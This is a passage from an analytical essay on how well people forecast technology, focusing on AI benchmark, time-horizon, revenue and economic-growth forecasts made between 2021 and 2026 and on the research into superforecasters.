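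Gambhir, Green and colleagues (2021) also documented the opposite mistake. *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?* compared three ways of estimating costs with what happened during the 2010s. All three underestimated how fast offshore wind would become cheaper and how fast nuclear power would become more expensive. According to Way and colleagues, carbon capture has not become cheaper in fifty years of commercial use. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament were too optimistic about both carbon capture and hydrogen.

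Way and colleagues divide technologies into two groups. Most have had roughly constant inflation-adjusted costs for as long as anyone has measured them. A small group, which includes transistors, solar panels and batteries, improves by a steady percentage every year for decades. The best guess for most technologies is therefore a no-change forecast, the prediction that a quantity will stay where it is, but that guess is badly wrong for the few that keep improving.

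A forecaster can often tell which group a technology belongs to before the outcome is known. The clearest sign is a long record of steady improvement, which solar power had in 2010 and nuclear power did not. The product's design is another sign. Factories make millions of identical solar panels, whereas engineers partly redesign each huge nuclear plant for its site. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much each customer needs them altered, and researchers convert the ratings into a likely rate of improvement. This avoids asking experts to forecast costs, which they do badly. In tests on solar and wind power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%.

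### Exponential or S-curve?

Even a long record of growth doesn't guarantee that growth will continue, because an exponential trend may be the early part of an S-curve. The table shows three quantities that start at 1 and at first double every period. One has no ceiling, and the other two have ceilings of 1,000 and 100.

| Period | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
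| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 72 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

After four doubling periods, the quantity with no ceiling and the one with a ceiling of 1,000 differ by about 1%, and the one with a ceiling of 100 is only 13% below the first. Six periods later, the quantity with no ceiling is eleven times the one with a ceiling of 100.

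An S-curve of this type falls below the exponential by almost exactly the fraction of its ceiling that it has reached. At period 6, the quantity with a ceiling of 1,000 has reached 6% of that ceiling and is 6% below the exponential. To detect a ceiling twenty times today's level, a researcher would have to know both the quantity and its earlier growth rate to within about 5%. METR's margin of error for a single model can be many times wider than that. Measuring many models reduces the error, but not to 5%.

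In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and concluded that growth had passed its steepest point on 6 June 2025. Their curve fit the data more closely than METR's exponential, but it had an extra adjustable parameter, and the two teams used different fitting methods. METR fitted the logarithm of the time horizon, which gives every doubling the same weight, while Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, so the few most recent models largely determined the curve's shape.

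An S-curve levels off at twice its height at the steepest point. The fitted curve was steepest in June 2025, when the best model's time horizon was about an hour and a half, so it implied a ceiling of roughly three hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released early in 2026, reached an estimated 12 hours, and even the lower end of METR's range was well above three. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026) rebuilds METR's chart from public data on 228 tasks and still shows an exponential rise.

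Ge and colleagues had said that they weren't offering a forecast, and that data alone can't rule out either curve. That warning holds even though their S-curve failed. They also modeled AI ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for training it to reason step by step. When several S-curves begin at different times, their product can look like a single steady exponential until the last one flattens. On this account, the trend will last only as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving, and the chart can't show whether another is coming.

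A sceptic who expects a trend to slow therefore needs a reason from outside the data. Some limits are certain, such as a benchmark's top score of 100% or the number of people a disease can infect, while others are guesses, such as how low solar costs can fall. A forecaster who can name the limit and roughly where it lies has a case for caution that others can check. Someone who says only that all exponentials end is right, but hasn't given a reason to expect this one to end soon.

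### Capability, adoption and economic effect

Time horizons measure what AI systems can do. Whether people use them and whether the economy grows faster as a result are separate questions. Someone can underreact to one of these and be right about another. Wise found that people predicted the effects of new technology significantly less accurately than the technology itself. Kott and Perconti scored whether technologies were ready instead of whether they were adopted, because armies may not buy a working weapon until they have a war to fight.

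The best-known argument that AI's effects will come slowly is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They treat the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and the adoption of those products as separate steps that move at different speeds. Adoption includes the slow reorganisation of work around the products. Factories took some forty years to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines around electric motors. Safety rules slow adoption further in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous.

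Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between how many people have tried a technology and how much they use it. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the full effects to take decades, and someone could accept all the data in METR's chart and still agree with them.

The main question is whether AI spreads at the pace of earlier technologies. Electricity needed new wires and motors, while a company can start using an AI system the day it comes out, and a capable enough system could do some of the reorganising that adoption requires. Narayanan and Kapoor's critics can also point to the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which measures adoption rather than capability and grew faster than superforecasters expected. But a company can pay for AI long before its output rises.

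Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked separately about AI's capabilities and its economic effects in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants first gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost any freelance programming job that takes an expert five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The descriptions covered what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone was using it.

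The economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. They also forecast American economic growth, both overall and in each scenario. The table shows median forecasts of average annual growth for the five years leading to 2050, with AI company employees and policy researchers combined as "AI experts".

| Group | Growth, all things considered | Growth if AI progress is rapid |
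|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

An economy that grows by 2.5% a year doubles in 28 years, one that grows by 3.5% in 20, and one that grows by 5.3% in 13. Even in a world where machines outdo people at most tasks, the typical economist expects growth at a rate America already saw after the Second World War. In that world, the economists also expect the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050.

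Karger and colleagues then calculated that the experts' disagreement about the economy came mostly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views of how fast AI would improve. So an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth hasn't necessarily missed the progress in AI. The economists who gave that figure put a 61% chance on moderate or rapid progress, and cited slow adoption, an ageing population and the history of earlier technologies as reasons for their modest growth forecasts.

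Those reasons may be mistaken, but nobody can check them yet, because a forecast of growth under rapid progress can be scored only if rapid progress happens. The sample is also small, since about 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than the invited group as a whole, but the results changed little when Karger and colleagues adjusted for these differences.

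### What revisions can show

Researchers can examine how people revise their forecasts even when the outcome is decades away. The main idea, which the economist William Nordhaus set out in *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987), is that nobody should be able to predict the direction of a good forecaster's next revision.

Amira, the translator who began with a 20% chance that software would take over the agency's routine work, shows why. Before the trial, there was a 28% chance of a good score, which should raise her estimate to 43%, and a 72% chance of a poorer one, which should lower it to 11%. Weighted by their chances, those two figures average 20%, her starting estimate. If she had expected the trial to raise her estimate on average, she should have raised it before the trial began.

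Nordhaus therefore proposed checking whether one revision helps to predict the next. In the economic and energy forecasts he examined, upward revisions tended to follow upward revisions because the forecasters were taking in news gradually.

The same principle limits how often a forecast can climb. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 900 events a 10% chance, so that 90 of them will happen. If some of these forecasts later rise to 90%, nine in ten of those events must happen for the forecaster to be well calibrated. Since only 90 events happen in all, at most 100 of the 900 forecasts, or one in nine, can ever reach 90%.

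A single climb from 10% to 90% therefore doesn't show that a forecaster underreacted. But if six of a forecaster's 20 unrelated forecasts of 10% later climbed to 90%, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because a well-calibrated forecaster would see six or more such climbs at most about 2% of the time. This calculation, like the one for repeated surprises, assumes that the events are unrelated, but most AI milestones are related.

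Once outcomes are known, a more direct test is to compare the size of each forecast revision with the error that remains after it. If forecasters use their information fully, revisions don't help predict the remaining error. If they move too little, an upward revision tends to leave the forecast too low. The economists Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko applied this test in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (2015). For the average inflation forecast of American professionals, they found that an upward revision of one percentage point left the forecast about 1.2 points too low, on average.

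That looks like strong underreaction, but Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and colleagues found in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020) that the typical individual forecaster moves too far, even while the average of all forecasters moves too little.

A group's average forecast can move too little even when each forecaster responds correctly to the evidence. Suppose a group of forecasters all expect a market to grow by 100%, and then each receives one private clue, such as a conversation with a supplier. The clues are so noisy that the best response is to move halfway towards the figure the clue suggests. The market grows by 140%, and the clues also average 140%. If everyone responds correctly, the average forecast rises to 120%, which is 20 points too low because each person lacks the others' clues.

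If everyone instead overreacts and moves 70% of the way, the average rises to 128%, which is still 12 points short, so it still seems to underreact. But a forecaster whose clue suggested 160% has moved to 142%, when the right response was 130%. A survey median that lags events may therefore come from individuals who overreact. To find out whether people underreact, a researcher has to follow the same individuals over time.

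### The panel's second thoughts about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panel members twice how much AI will matter by 2040. Between 2025 and 2026, the experts' average rating rose by 0.20, to 8.06, and the superforecasters' by 0.39, to 7.89. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. The most common answer among superforecasters changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century", and the share of experts who thought "technology of the century" most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

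This single upward move can't show that the panel was catching up with what it should have known in 2025, because a sound forecaster's revisions average out to zero only over many occasions. The 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times don't count as 264 separate tests, since all of them were reacting to the same nine months of AI news. They also disagreed about what that news meant, with 15% of the whole group raising their rating by more than one level and 11% lowering it by more than one.

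Several upward revisions in a row would be better evidence of underreaction, but still not proof. Suppose a forecaster gives a trend a 50% chance of being exponential and a 50% chance of being about to flatten. Each year, growth has a 90% chance of staying fast if the trend is exponential, and a 60% chance if it is flattening. After a fast year, the forecaster should raise the chance of an exponential to 60%. After a slow year, the forecaster should lower it to 20%. Three-quarters of first years will be fast, so most first revisions will be small rises, and the less frequent but larger falls will balance them on average. There is a 39% chance of four fast years in a row, which would take the forecaster to 60%, 69%, 77% and 84%. Critics would think the forecaster was always behind, even though every revision was correct.

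Researchers can distinguish a justifiably cautious forecaster from one who underreacts by how much each revises their estimates. They can also look at a slow year, when the cautious forecaster's estimate should fall sharply. They also need questions on which the trend might have gone the other way, as it did for nuclear power, because a cautious forecaster who is wrong about AI may be right about those.

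The panel's answers suggest a promising test. The superforecasters started 0.36 below the experts and finished 0.17 below them, so about half the gap closed in nine months. If superforecasters keep moving towards the experts' earlier answers, on this question and on unrelated ones, anyone could use those answers to predict their revisions. That would mean the superforecasters were giving too little weight to information they could have used from the start. The ratings can't be checked against reality until 2040, but this test needs only a few more rounds of the survey.

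## How forecasts of AI progress have fared since 2021

Since 2021, researchers have collected many forecasts about AI with deadlines only months or a few years away. Enough of those deadlines have passed to compare groups of forecasters. Most forecasts of benchmark scores and company revenue were too low, but forecasters in the same contests were often too optimistic about other subjects.

### Steinhardt's contests, 2021 to 2023

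In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Between 60 and 70 people forecast the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two tested whether AI could recognise what happens in a video and classify images altered to fool it.

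| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best MATH score at the start of the contest was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 21% by 2023, 31% by 2024 and 52% by 2025, but AI made almost four years of expected progress in one. The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% prediction intervals. In *AI Forecasting One Year In*, Steinhardt (2022) recalls being surprised in 2021 that the forecasters expected a score as high as 52% by 2025.

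The size of the first-year error was partly due to chance. A model called Minerva set the MATH record on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline, and the previous best was about 7%. If its developers had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. That timing doesn't affect how the 2025 forecast is judged, because AI had nearly reached it three years early.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had not tried hard enough, since the prizes averaged about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty they could express. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, to predict the best MATH score in 2026. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that it would be higher than the score AI reached in 2022.

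After this surprise, Steinhardt published personal forecasts for the second year. By June 2023 the best MATH score had risen to 69.6% and the best MMLU score to 86.4%. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), Steinhardt reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of its forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both well within the expected range. The combined forecast from users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was slightly better.

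Hypermind's forecasters did reasonably well on MATH but again badly underestimated progress on MMLU. In July 2022, their median forecast for the MMLU score in June 2023 was 72.5%. Steinhardt pointed out at the time that combining the strengths of two existing models should already give about 74%. Anyone could have made the same calculation from published results, so this is a clear case of underreaction.

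Steinhardt had also published the reasoning behind the personal forecasts, so readers can check whether they were right for the right reasons. For MATH, Steinhardt had listed possible improvements, such as better prompts and larger models, and found it easy to imagine them adding about 14 points. The score rose by 19 points. Steinhardt judges that most of the listed improvements did contribute, but had forgotten that developers train larger models on more data. Two good forecasts are weak evidence of skill, but luck is a less likely explanation when the reasoning was also mostly correct.

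Results were more mixed for another set of questions about AI, which Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, commissioned on Metaculus in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had been resolved. The forecasts showed no overall lean towards fast or slow progress, because forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. When they overestimated progress, they usually did so by a wide margin. Prieto doubts that all these measures are good indicators of AI progress; one, for example, tracked supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

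### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, some of them superforecasters and the rest specialists in one of the subjects, to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Of the 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025. Three of these were about benchmark scores, and one was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

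| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

How badly this reflects on the superforecasters depends on how closely the four outcomes were linked. If they were unrelated, the superforecasters' figures imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures a chance of about 1 in 500, roughly 65 times higher. But faster AI progress makes all four more likely. If they were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would equal each group's lowest figure. That was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts, so the experts' chance would be only about four times higher. The true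 gap is probably somewhere in between.

Steinhardt notes that in the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would be above 55% in 2024, because they had not taken account of Minerva. The experts gave much higher forecasts, perhaps partly because they had heard about Minerva before they answered. One participant later cited Steinhardt's first contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

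Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology when they forecast the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity and how much carbon dioxide machines would remove directly from the air that year.

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters | Experts | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide removed, million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

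The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts better on AI and worse on climate technology. Specialists may expect too much change in their own field, in which case the AI experts did better partly because AI happened to move fast. But the AI and climate experts were mostly different people, so the AI experts may have had better grounds for expecting rapid change.

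Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate of these groups was 0.18 standard deviations, about the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

Individual participants were no more accurate than two simple formulas, a no-change forecast and a trend extrapolation. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple formulas are hard to beat on those. A no-change forecast would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks. A person's average score over a mixed set of questions can therefore hide very poor forecasts on the few subjects that change fast. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median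 may have beaten the no-change forecast, but there was no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting tournament in which specialists were more worried than superforecasters, especially about AI. Four months of discussion barely changed either side's view. The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but accurate participants were neither more nor less worried about the risks by 2100 than inaccurate ones. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, so early results could reveal little about whether they were right.

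### The AI Digest survey for 2025

At the turn of 2025 the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI progress over the coming year, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analysed the results. Most participants were fairly new to the field. Half of all participants expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, far earlier than most forecasters did, so this group should have been the least likely to expect slow progress.

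| Measure at the end of 2025 | Latest figure shown at the time | Median forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
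| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who named technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The second figures for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath come from OpenAI's o3 model, whose results arrived around the time of the survey.

These forecasts were much better than those of 2021. Two of the five benchmark medians were almost exact, one was too high, and the other two were 13 and 20 points too low. Some participants expected AI companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores because these might suggest that their models were dangerous. Participants also forecast OpenAI's own ratings of its models' risks. They gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical and biological risk would rise, and it did.

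Revenue was the largest miss, partly because the survey gave participants an outdated baseline. The $4.7 billion figure was OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the correct total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied 3.4-fold growth from the outdated baseline, and the same growth from the correct one would have given about $22 billion. The outdated baseline therefore accounts for roughly half of the error in proportional terms. The rest arose because revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025, while many participants said they had assumed it would double or triple.

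Epoch AI also compared participants who expected machines to outdo people at everything by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group gave higher benchmark forecasts, and the second was slightly more accurate overall, though the difference was small enough to be chance. Higher forecasts were more accurate on Cybench and OSWorld but less accurate on SWE-bench Verified. One year of benchmark scores is therefore not enough to tell who is right about 2030, particularly since some people who expect human-level AI late don't think benchmarks measure progress towards it well.

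### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began regularly surveying a panel about AI in June 2025 and plans to survey the same people until 2028. The panel has 339 experts, made up of 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. It also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

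The panelists give a low, middle and high estimate for most quantities and explain their reasoning. For some questions about the far future, they forecast how the panel will vote. For example, the organisers' *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that AI progress has been rapid. The organisers first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and corrected it after readers pointed out the difference.

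In 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the FrontierMath benchmark to reach 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. 23% of experts and 6% of the public expected AI to reach 90% by then. According to Todd, the best score was 94% by September 2026. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of its members, but still forecast too low a score. AI Digest's readers, by contrast, correctly forecast the end-of-2025 score a year ahead. Todd's figure for that score agrees with Epoch AI's.

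LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In a late 2025 survey, the median expert expected the best score on its hardest problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median forecast. Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025.

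A reader commenting on the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and a score of 53% would mean eight. Todd may have used a later result on the same problems, which would explain the difference, though neither source confirms this. Both figures are far above the forecast, but with so few problems, a system that solves a third of such problems on average might easily solve three or seven on one test. The reader also noted that the best earlier models had each solved one problem, but not always the same one, and together they had solved three. The jump from one to five therefore exaggerates how much AI as a whole had improved.

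Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The latest figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

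Todd writes that most people expected 3 hours and that AI reached it in April. According to the panel's figures, AI had reached the public's median forecast, but the other two medians were still slightly higher than METR's figure, with more than seven months to go. Todd's April date may be when the model was announced. Todd himself forecast 6 hours, and in October that seemed on course.

Todd also reports that most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and that the true figure was 5.7%. According to Murphy and colleagues, the organisers had shown the panelists a starting figure of 2% of working hours for late 2024. The researchers who produced that figure later revised it to a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If Todd's numbers refer to the same measure, the share had probably already reached the level the panelists forecast. In that case, their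 forecast was too low because the starting figure was too low, even though they overestimated growth: they expected the share to double in about a year, and it grew by only about 40% from the revised midpoint.

### Which groups underestimated AI most

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent AI progress the most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Experts also did better than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament and in Steinhardt's 2023 comparison. But Steinhardt placed the Metaculus crowd above both, so people without special expertise could do well if they followed the subject.

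The panel gives weaker support. In its first three surveys, the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. But experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, with superforecasters expecting slightly less. By spring 2026, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts on some questions. They expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2037. The superforecasters' median date for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives before 2100, was also three years earlier than the experts'. Todd's ranking of experts and superforecasters may therefore describe 2022 better than 2026.

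Working in the AI industry seems to have made little difference to people's forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and found no consistent gap. Of 408 comparisons, 7.8% were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The groups could still turn out to differ in accuracy once more questions have answers.

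Most of the benchmark scores and revenue figures in these surveys rose during the same fast period, so they provide only a few independent tests. In the RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that the field still has too few resolved forecasts to judge calibration. They also find that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, so researchers keep having to write new questions.

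Todd writes of AI capabilities and revenue that "almost everyone underestimated it," but he notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. AI Digest's readers overestimated how much AI would worry Americans, and the Metaculus crowd overestimated the growth in research papers. The claim that people underreact to AI is strongest for AI's performance on well-defined tasks and for revenue.

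### Why the forecasts were too low

Many forecasters may have made the same two mistakes as Todd, expecting the faster trend to revert and misreading gains on a logarithmic scale. The surveys show that outdated starting figures also mattered. Each explanation implies different numerical forecasts, so the forecasts can help distinguish between them.

If an outdated starting figure causes the error, correcting it and keeping the forecaster's growth rate should make the forecast accurate. This correction would have more than removed the panel's error on AI-assisted work and removed about half of AI Digest's error on revenue. An outdated starting figure is also consistent with the superforecasters' first answers on MATH, which they gave without taking account of Minerva. A participant in both Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament suspected that Hypermind's display of current scores lowered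 the less informed forecasters' predictions, which would be ordinary anchoring.

If forecasters expect a trend to fade, their forecasts should show slower growth than the recent rate. The panel's forecasts of the 80% time horizon fit this well. The table shows the doubling times these forecasts imply, starting from a horizon of 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026.

| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | Implied doubling time until then | Median year for 8 hours | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
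|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months | 2028 | 10 to 20 months |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months | 2030 | 29 to 39 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 8.4 months | 2037 | 7 to 8 years |

If the 80% horizon doubled about every three and a half months, as in METR's recent trend, it would grow from 1.5 hours in April to about 7.5 hours by December. The experts' and superforecasters' medians imply a doubling time much closer to the older trend's seven and a half months. All three groups then expected growth to slow much further. Todd's forecast of 6 hours implies a doubling time of about four months, close to the faster trend.

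The experts' forecast for 2030 requires growth to become at least eight times slower than the recent trend. This looks like the trend damping that Harvey and Reimers found in forecasts people made from sales charts. Some panelists may have had a good reason to expect a slowdown, or doubted that METR could find enough long tasks to go on measuring, but a slowdown that large would need a strong reason.

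Even forecasters with a good record can lag behind the trend. Ajeya Cotra, who came third among AI Digest's 421 participants, made new predictions in January 2026. Cotra reports in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that the January forecast for the 50% time horizon already seemed clearly too conservative by early March.

The evidence that forecasters misread logarithmic scales is weaker. Someone who makes that mistake should forecast roughly equal point gains each year, but in 2021 Hypermind's forecasters expected the MATH score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52%, multiplying by between 1.5 and 1.8 at each step. They underestimated MATH because Minerva raised the score sevenfold at once, which no smooth curve would have predicted. The panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro don't fit either, because the median expert expected gains to shrink from about 7 points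 in the first year to fewer than 5 points a year after that. Expecting growth to fade explains that pattern better.

Todd's account of making this mistake is still good evidence that some people make it. People can also overcorrect for it. Several of AI Digest's participants overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because they reasoned that scores rise steeply in the middle of an S-curve.

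Some of the error had no clear cause in the forecasters' reasoning. Nobody could have known from the 2024 revenue figures that the next year's growth would be almost fivefold. The table gives the most likely reason for each main result.

| Forecasters and date | Forecast | Outcome | Most likely reason for the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | 50.3% | A sudden jump, published on the day of the deadline |
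| Hypermind, 2022 | 72.5% on MMLU by June 2023 | 86.4% | Too little weight on published results |
| Superforecasters and experts, 2022 | 2.3% and 8.6% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025 | Unclear |
| Superforecasters and experts, 2022 | Hydrogen at $4.50 and $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 | $7.50 | Too much optimism about a new technology |
| AI Digest readers, turn of 2025 | 40% on FrontierMath by end of 2025 | 40.7% | Almost no error |
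| AI Digest readers, turn of 2025 | $16 billion in revenue by end of 2025 | $30.4 billion | About half from an old starting figure, half from unexpectedly fast growth |
| Most panelists, 2025 | AI assists with 4% of work by end of 2025 | 5.7% | An old starting figure |
| Panel experts, 2025 | 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 | Probably expecting growth to fade |
| Panel experts, late 2025 | 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hardest problems in 2026 | At least 33% | Expecting growth to fade, and a noisy test |
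| Panel experts, spring 2026 | 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Expecting a return to the older trend |

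## What forecasting skill is and whether it carries over to technology

The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching Olympiad gold by 2025 had earned that title by forecasting other subjects, mainly elections, wars and treaties. Researchers who ask them about AI assume that their accuracy carries over. Whether it does depends on why they are accurate.

### The Good Judgment Project

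From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a series of forecasting tournaments. Five university-based groups recruited volunteers and competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. One group, the Good Judgment Project, won by a wide margin every year. Its leaders included the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, who describe the results with colleagues in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*.

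*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the tournament. More than 2,200 people started, all with at least a bachelor's degree, so participants were compared with other educated volunteers, not the general public. The researchers randomly assigned some to 45 minutes of training in probability and some to work in teams. Both the training and the teamwork made people more accurate. After the first year, the researchers picked the 60 most accurate participants, about the top 2%, called them superforecasters and put them in five teams of 12.

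Picking winners this way can reward luck. If 2,000 people each call ten coin tosses, about two will get all ten right, and those two will average about five the next time. Statisticians call this decline regression to the mean. The superforecasters' accuracy did not decline in the second year. Mellers and colleagues use a Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so the table halves their figures to match the scale used so far.

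| Group in the second year | Forecasts from a question's first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Working alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| In teams, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Superforecasters were slightly more accurate in a question's first week than untrained people working alone were in its last week. All these questions stayed open for at least a month, so the superforecasters were at least three weeks ahead. This is good evidence that some people see events coming weeks earlier than others, at least in geopolitics.

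Part of this lead came from working with one another. Teamwork also helped randomly chosen volunteers, and superforecasters had the best teammates available. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* puts the correlation between a person's accuracy in one year and the next at 0.65, which suggests that some of the difference between individuals was luck. Someone two standard deviations better than average in one year should therefore be only about 1.3 standard deviations better in the next. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters showed no such regression toward the mean two years in a row, over hundreds of questions. Their elite teams probably made up for it.

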